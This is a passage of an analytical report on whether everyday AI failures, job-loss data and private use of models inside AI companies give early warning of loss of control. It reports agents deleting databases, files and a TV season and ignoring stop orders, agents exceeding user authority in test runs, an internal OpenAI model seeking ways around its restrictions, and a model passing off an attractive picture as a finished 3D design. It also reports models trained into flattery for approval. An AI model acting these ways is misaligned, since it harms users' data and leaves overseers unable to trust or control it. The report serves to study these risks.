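People might draw the wrong lesson about stronger systems from everyday failures, even highly visible ones. One rough way to judge a failure is to ask whether it would lessen or worsen as models improve.

Flattery looks like the kind of failure that gets worse as models become more capable. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. The April update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. Learning to win approval instead of helping is a small example of a problem that greatly worries alignment researchers. A more capable model could win approval much less obviously, and strategic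 systems may give fewer warnings of any kind. The episode was therefore a warning sign, although users could recognise the flattery without knowing how the model was trained.

The deleted inbox is more ambiguous. An agent that ignores an order to stop looks like a small case of loss of control, but if Yue is right about the cause, it had forgotten its instruction to wait, and better memory would fix that. People who fear far more capable systems expect them to remember their instructions and act against them anyway.

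The resemblance still has some value, because an agent that can destroy things and can't be reliably stopped is dangerous whether it forgets its instructions or refuses to follow them. OpenAI later found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember helped to keep them aligned, so Yue's mishap did point to a weakness that stronger systems shared. But OpenAI's internal model also kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models had given up, and no one would have expected that from a list of lost files and emails.

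Other everyday harms may draw attention away from loss of control. Better crisis support and age checks might prevent many of the harms that parents fear, and fraud investigators might catch most voice-cloning gangs, without anyone getting better at controlling capable agents. Officials have limited time, and success with these problems could persuade them that they were managing the risks of AI as a whole.

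Companies also have an incentive to fix symptoms rather than causes. OpenAI's late-night change to GPT-4o's instructions was a fix of this kind. Its later changes went deeper. It added tests for flattery and said that behavioural problems, including deception, could now block a launch. Replit's separation of databases limited the damage its agent could do by disregarding orders, but did not reduce the agent's tendency to disregard them. Such limits are sensible engineering, and a more dangerous agent would need them too, but they also mean that the next act of disobedience may do no harm and so go unnoticed.

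### Getting used to failures

Fourteen months after Lemkin lost his database, an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and apologised. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Reddit users blamed the owner. In October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, another agent deleted a finished television season from a production server. In November Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who recovered them through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* presented his story as the latest in a series of such mishaps.

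People in these cases mostly learned to be more careful. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that next time he would challenge what the agent told him. Yue called her own case a "rookie mistake". Fortune (2026) wrote that she was the most talked-about person at Meta for a day because she had been caught out, so the story was as much about her embarrassment as about the agent. Businesses drew similar conclusions, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises them on limiting agents' autonomy, containing failures and recovering from mistakes. These lessons are useful, and Bernardi and colleagues would count them as adaptation, but few of them concern systems that people might be unable to stop.

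People who are used to agent failures are not necessarily complacent about them. Baude lost nothing permanently, and it is reasonable to be calm about a failure that a backup can undo. People who shrug at deleted files might still react strongly to something new. Repeated failures also let researchers measure the problem instead of relying on anecdotes. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026 a team from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of several thousand test runs. Few people will panic at that figure, but a regulator can use it more easily than a screenshot of one failure.

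The best evidence that consumer harm can draw attention to larger dangers comes from the American courts. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints mostly concern unfounded safety claims, harm to children, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions. But the states also raise the danger of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

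Eight states probably sued OpenAI because of harm to consumers, since they accuse it of much the same conduct that they had recently accused Meta of over social media. But as evidence about rogue agents, they cite OpenAI's own admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal environment. Without that disclosure, they could have said much less about rogue agents from the failures of public products alone.

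## Job losses and public alarm

The generality-first case also relies on job losses, which could affect far more people than incidents such as an agent deleting someone's files, because nearly every household depends on wages. If capable agents spread through workplaces, some employers will use them instead of staff. Governments count the unemployed every month, so no AI company could keep the losses secret, and politicians who ignored them would risk their seats. Erdil and Barnett expect this kind of visible displacement.

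Mass unemployment would easily pass several of the tests for legible evidence, because anyone can see it, statisticians outside the AI industry measure it, and people know that others have read the same headlines. It is less clear whether outsiders could trace the lost jobs to AI or would see them as a sign of larger dangers. The signal also has to arrive early, and so far it has been slow and hard to interpret.

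### What the employment figures show

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, has looked for large effects of AI on jobs and found none. Its researchers measured how American workers were divided among occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should have been working in the occupations most at risk, but the researchers found broad stability. The mix of occupations had already begun to shift before ChatGPT, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI*. The Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

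However, companies could stop hiring junior programmers for a year without changing the occupational mix much. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for smaller effects in the records of ADP, a payroll company. Their data cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", a rating of how susceptible a job's tasks are to automation by a language model.

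They also found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. By 2026 there were about 89 young workers in exposed jobs for every 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace, a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

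This gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew in those where people mainly use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the economists control for education. It is also wider in ADP's records than in national surveys, and ADP's records include relatively many large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and the pattern across ages is hard to explain by interest rates alone. The gap also persists when the economists leave out technology firms or account for remote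 work.

Other economists have reached different answers with different data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey up to August 2026. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but are not officially counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but they still found no significant increase that summer. Across occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment rose with the scope for remote work.

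*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that compares college majors, finds much worse effects. Among new graduates from the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

These results may be compatible. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate does not reflect the change. Averages can also hide losses concentrated in some majors. If a fifth of graduates took the most exposed majors, a five-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss.

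Studies disagree more sharply about wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with employers adjusting headcount but not base pay. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, economists could not agree on whether AI was reducing jobs or pay, or whether any effect was large enough to matter.

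### A faster gauge of ability

Researchers can find out what agents can do long before economists can see what employers do with them. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents can complete paid freelance work from start to finish. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the work includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good.

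When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

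Better equipment explains some of the earlier rise. The testers gave agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft like a demanding client. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with an average freelance fee of $600. An employer could make the same improvements, though, so the higher scores are probably a better guide to what agents can do at work.

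The index is about jobs, but its tests also turned up a small example of a safety problem, an agent producing work that looks right but isn't. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model. Human judges could discover this by opening the model, though a client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. An automated judge that the testers had calibrated on older systems estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the human judges' figure.

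Completing a commission is still easier for AI models than holding a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The index is a good early measure of ability, but a government cannot use it to determine how many people are about to lose their jobs.

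### Why job figures lag behind

A company that buys an agent needs time to decide what the agent may do, reorganise work around it and learn how to check its results before the company can manage with fewer people. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for anyone to detect its effects on recent graduates.

Payroll records suggest that companies that need fewer people often begin by not filling vacancies. Nobody is dismissed at that point, and the applicants who would have been hired can't be identified. A young programmer who gets forty rejections cannot tell whether the cause was AI, high interest rates or stronger candidates.

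Official records can miss the same people. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims, in partnership with the state's Employment Development Department. Claims are a sensible source because they are prompt and come from real workers, but people generally need a work history to claim, so a graduate who never gets a first job will usually not appear. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that AI mostly reduces hiring, the tracker may show little until employers start dismissing experienced staff.

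Economists also disagree about which jobs to watch. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that researchers use five competing measures of jobs' exposure to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). Two record what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. The others use experts' judgement of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's rating of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The measures differ most on telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whose jobs many people consider most at risk. Economists who use different measures may therefore draw different conclusions from the same payroll records.

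Layoffs have causes other than AI. Some observers panicked when the technology executive Jack Dorsey laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half his workforce, in February 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) explains that economists have often suspected executives of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Job losses can also look smaller than they are in a healthy economy and larger in a weak one. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, found mounting evidence in September that the American labour market was regaining momentum, and displaced workers find other jobs sooner in such a market.

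Even promptly published data describe an earlier generation of AI. The latest figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, published in August 2026, end in June. Fable 5.2 set its record on the Remote Labor Index five months after that.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, without waiting for clearer figures, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a statement on AI's economic effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates. Within days it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It says the risks could include large-scale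 job displacement, and the benefits could include much higher living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people.

The statement does not discuss labour data. The warning against delay comes from Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who was on leave at Anthropic, and who said in the announcement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Chakraborty (2026) explains in *AI Experts Urge Governments to Prepare for Economic Disruption* that governments that wait for definitive evidence of disruption may respond only after the economy has already changed. This is the same evidence dilemma that arises with safety tests, applied to employment.

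John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the demand absurd. He objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. His objection is strongest against measures that would restrict AI or direct its development. It is much weaker against better measurement, which even people who see no crisis support. The America First Policy Institute, for example, thinks that any effect of AI on net employment has probably been positive, but still wants the Department of Labor to track AI's effects on workers more closely.

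The signatories had not reached a consensus about jobs either. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on employment. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to the newsletter Platformer, as reposted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement was deliberately short and vague, as Axios observes, and this helped people who disagreed to sign it.

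The signatories included OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Insiders like these presumably know better than most economists what unreleased models can do, although their companies also benefit when investors expect a transformation. The alarm came mostly from the speed of AI progress, since job losses had barely appeared in the national figures. Grace's account of how people come to take a danger seriously fits the episode well, because politicians who feared looking foolish could now cite 16 Nobel laureates.

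### Fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than 70 per cent of Americans said they worried that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently", according to the same Built In article that describes how little effect Yale's researchers had found. The worry was therefore widespread before most of the losses had happened, if they happen at all. That could help a government act early, since voters would not need persuading that AI might threaten their jobs. But it also makes a further rise in worry a poor warning sign, because when most people are already worried, it is hard to tell from a poll whether they are responding to a new danger.

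It is harder to say whether this worry makes people more concerned about losing control of AI. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show whether the same people also fear a catastrophe. To learn whether one fear affects the other, pollsters would have to ask the same people about both repeatedly and see whether one rose or fell as the other changed.

There are reasons to expect either result. Both fears depend on AI being very capable, and someone who has watched an agent do most of their job may find it easier to believe that a stronger one could evade its overseers. Both fears can also lead to the same demand. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who signed the statement, told his followers that the industry's focus on AGI amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". A government that agreed with him and discouraged work on AGI would also slow development of the systems that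 alignment researchers fear, even if it cared only about wages.

Most remedies for unemployment would not stop AI companies from building systems that they could not reliably control, though. Retraining, wage subsidies and a more generous safety net could make automation much less painful, and might even weaken opposition to faster development. People can easily discuss job losses without discussing loss of control, as in the statement, which names job displacement as a risk but does not mention control.

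Forecasts about jobs can also damage the credibility of other warnings. The America First Policy Institute quotes a prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. It contrasts this with data showing no such effect so far. If unemployment stays low for several more years, people may conclude that AI experts exaggerate in general. That would be a mistake, though an easy one to make, because an AI system could be dangerous without replacing many workers.

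### Job losses in a science-first world

In the science-first ordering, AI would replace relatively few workers until it had automated most research, so unemployment would be a late sign of danger. Unemployment might also rise suddenly, if Paleka is right that automation outside research will be abrupt.

Researchers would lose work first, and there are not many of them. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes. If the council cut its staff to that size, some economists would lose their jobs, but the national unemployment rate would not change.

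Mathematicians are the first large example. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) describes a meeting in early August at OpenAI's offices, where leading mathematicians discussed what people would do once AI surpassed them. Younger mathematicians have more to lose because few of them have permanent posts. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), the MIT students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. They had planned to survey only their own department, but the questionnaire spread, and 268 people at almost 60 institutions replied anonymously.

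Nearly 70 per cent of respondents to an MIT mathematics department survey said they were becoming less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). More than three quarters said the pace of AI was draining their motivation. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, but many paid for it anyway, mostly because they were afraid of falling behind colleagues who used it. About 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month from modest stipends on ChatGPT's most expensive plan.

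The sample is small, and unhappy people may have been more likely to answer. Some respondents who say they may leave will stay. But respondents know what is troubling them, because they can watch AI prove theorems in their own field. Researchers therefore do not have to separate AI's effect from that of interest rates, as they do in the payroll studies.

Most other people will find the signal easy to ignore. A reader may feel sorry for a few hundred gifted students without thinking that the rest of the world has changed, and the students are too few to sway an election. The connection to larger dangers is also indirect, since it depends on the argument that AI able to do original mathematics may soon be able to do much of AI research too.

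The mathematicians' answers also went out of date quickly. Nearly all of them replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that its models had produced. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. The proof also settled the original Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed that people and AI would prove the original hypothesis together around 2050. Computers have checked all of the proof's roughly 17 million lines of code, but mathematicians do not yet understand it.

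## Why science-first progress may hide its warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to publicise their theorems, because a famous proof advertises the model that found it and the company loses little by sharing it. A better training method is worth much more to a company while competitors don't have it. Outsiders may therefore hear least about automation in AI research, the field where it may matter most.

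The argument that science-first progress would hide its own warning signs rests on four claims. Frontier AI companies use their best models before anyone else can. The gap between internal and public models should widen once those models speed up research. As it widens, companies gain less from releasing their best models. To know how fast a company is really moving, outsiders would need its internal measurements, which are trade secrets. If all four claims hold, a company could automate most of its research while the public saw only a series of somewhat better assistants.

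Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made an early version of this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Outsiders had been able to follow AI progress fairly well because companies released most of what they built. Apollo warned that a company whose models did its research could speed up its progress without releasing anything, and nobody outside would notice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raised a similar worry in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop. CSET calls automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, meaning that governments might learn of a decisive change too late to prepare for it. The experts disagreed about how much automation would speed up progress. CSET cautions that new evidence may not settle the question, because people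 with opposite expectations can interpret the same results as consistent with their own views.

### Months of private use

Companies have always had their models before their customers did, if only because they test them first. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to a commenter on *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*. The same commenter estimated the delay for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that it had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, seven and three months before the remark, so the delay could have been 2 to 5 months or 6 to 9 months, depending on which version he meant. The commenter had the impression that periods of private use had stayed about the same or become shorter.

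Some internal models may never reach customers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staff can also get more out of a model than customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The number is rhetorical, but a company that can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem has an advantage that a comparison of single models would miss.

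The claim about early internal use is well supported, but by itself it is not very alarming, because a delay of a few months gives a company time to find faults before the public does.

### The same delay, a larger gap

The gap between internal and public models can widen even if companies release their models as promptly as before. Suppose a company releases every model four months after its own staff start using it. If its models begin to improve twice as fast, outsiders are still four months behind, but the models now improve twice as much in that time.

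A measure from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. *Model access for third parties* contains a forecast that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. If internal models are on the same trend, they can handle tasks 1.8 to 3.2 times as long as public ones can (the ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time). If the doubling time were twice as long, the same lag would give a ratio of only 1.3 to 1.8.

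The same forecast says the help that insiders get from AI could grow from twice what outsiders get to 60 times as much. That figure depends on a guess that the help will grow faster than exponentially, while the smaller ratios assume only that the present trend continues.

Such progress would look abrupt from outside. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* expects AI to become more useful fairly smoothly inside companies but in jumps outside them, because each release would contain more progress than the last. A company's staff could then experience Christiano's gradual takeoff while everyone else experienced something closer to what Yudkowsky feared. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public AI makes it more likely that AI will outpace society's ability to understand it and react.

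### Less reason to release

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects release delays to lengthen as well. To release a model, a company has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers and satisfy its lawyers. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want and AI researchers don't need, such as making slides or animated videos. This tedious work takes effort away from the next model.

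Meanwhile, the rewards for releasing a model shrink. Patel argues that a company that expects to build superintelligence soon will expect to earn far more from getting there first than from selling a little more access to its current models. Releases may also become unpopular. If each new model clearly puts another group of office workers out of a job, a company might fear government intervention, which research behind closed doors would not provoke. The case for generality-first progress depends on job losses alarming voters, but that alarm could also make companies more secretive.

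Patel is predicting what companies will do, but in late 2026 they still release strong models often. They also still face the financial pressure to release models that Field and colleagues heard about, and a company that holds back its best model risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for a company with a clear lead and enough money to ignore its customers for a while, and much weaker when several companies are close together.

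Companies could also withhold models because they are dangerous. Patel accepts that a company should take time to make a model safe, but he thinks a model too risky for the public is also too risky to use for building its successor. He would require companies to release a model publicly before using it to build the next one.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Most of this was speculation until Anthropic let METR in. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team did roughly as much work there as two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly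 for analysing the data. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models and did not get access to them, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those whose results a program or another model can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

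The part of the case that outsiders can follow depends on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI designed the original, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one.

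The 95 per cent confidence interval for this estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their real ability, in which case part of the later rise was catching up and the acceleration is smaller than it looks. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison misleading. METR gives both explanations, and the index alone isn't enough to choose between them.

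METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee said the biggest was probably hiring. But by October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, so the 80 per cent figure is a considered guess, though METR had seen more evidence than most.

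AI was mainly helping people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in this direction.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to show that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's speed. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from methods, so methods must improve three times as fast as before.

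Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that only labour speeds up. Progress in methods then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, she gets a range of roughly four to nine. She then raises the figure to about ten, because improvements get harder to find once the easiest have been made.

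In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds it striking that this matches her estimate of the boost researchers would need to double the overall pace. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra says her estimate could be much too high or too low. It would be too low if computing power is harder to replace with labour than she assumes, as Erdil and Barnett suspect.

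### What the public models left out

METR dated each internal model from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, so its chart also gives a rare measurement of the gap between internal and public models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared the best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September 2026 and found that the internal model led by about 5 AECI points on average. The average rises to 5.4 if he allows for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable, and falls to 4.5 under another assumption.

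This is evidence that the gap exists, but not that it is widening, because a single average over seven months can't show a trend. Points on the index are also hard to convert into time. When scores rise twice as fast, a five-point lead represents half as many months of progress, so a steady five-point gap could mean that Anthropic was releasing its models sooner than before.

The gap does affect what outsiders can conclude about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, when the Mythos model appeared, and otherwise the old rate. That reading no longer holds once the internal models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which he takes from the documentation for a Haiku model, to 1.9. But anyone who had read that documentation already knew about most of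 the acceleration, so in this case the internal models mainly strengthened evidence that was already public.

### A verdict without its evidence

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

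METR found no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which matter a great deal to the wider dispute. The company has internal data that bear directly on Erdil and Barnett's doubts about computing power, but because of the redaction, outside economists still have to borrow figures from manufacturing.

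Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety commitments, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is stronger than the first, because someone who fears a race to automate AI research should not want every competitor to have instructions. Unfortunately, the most convincing evidence that research has sped up may often reveal how the company did it.

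Shortly before METR published, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that a trustworthy verdict is a poor substitute for evidence. Scientists outside the industry have different incentives from company employees, but if they see only a conclusion, they can't judge the finding or tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepted that companies would insist on some redactions. In this case, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would help.

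METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. By the tests for legible evidence, METR's finding was easy to see and the Associated Press spread it widely, but readers had to take the central judgement on trust.

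Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, raises the same problem. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

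Some of the difference may come from the choice of baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic as comparing its speed with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared it with the past. If Anthropic's speed doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7. On METR's central figures for October, Anthropic could therefore have said truthfully that AI had not doubled its speed, even though its models were improving twice as fast as before. Readers of the public report could not have worked this out.

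The factor of two matters because Anthropic has made a commitment based on it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks as its models improve, contains a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

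METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later. The delay probably did little harm because the risk was still low, but the same delay would matter more if progress were faster.

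Anthropic may really have been unsure. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that its models scored too well for the tests to show further improvement, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its previous report, in February, had also relied on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey among the material behind that report. As standard tests saturate, a company has to rely more on this kind of evidence, which outsiders are least able to examine.

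### What companies reveal anyway

Outsiders can still learn a great deal about automated research from publicly available models. Kinniment and colleagues tested such models and found time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. From this evidence alone, a government would have good reason to expect that AI was speeding up research inside the companies, but it would not know by how much.

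The companies also volunteer information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz drops his initial scepticism about such documents because Anthropic had revealed many things, some of them alarming, that it did not have to. In praising the company, he assumes that it is not silently leaving out the worst.

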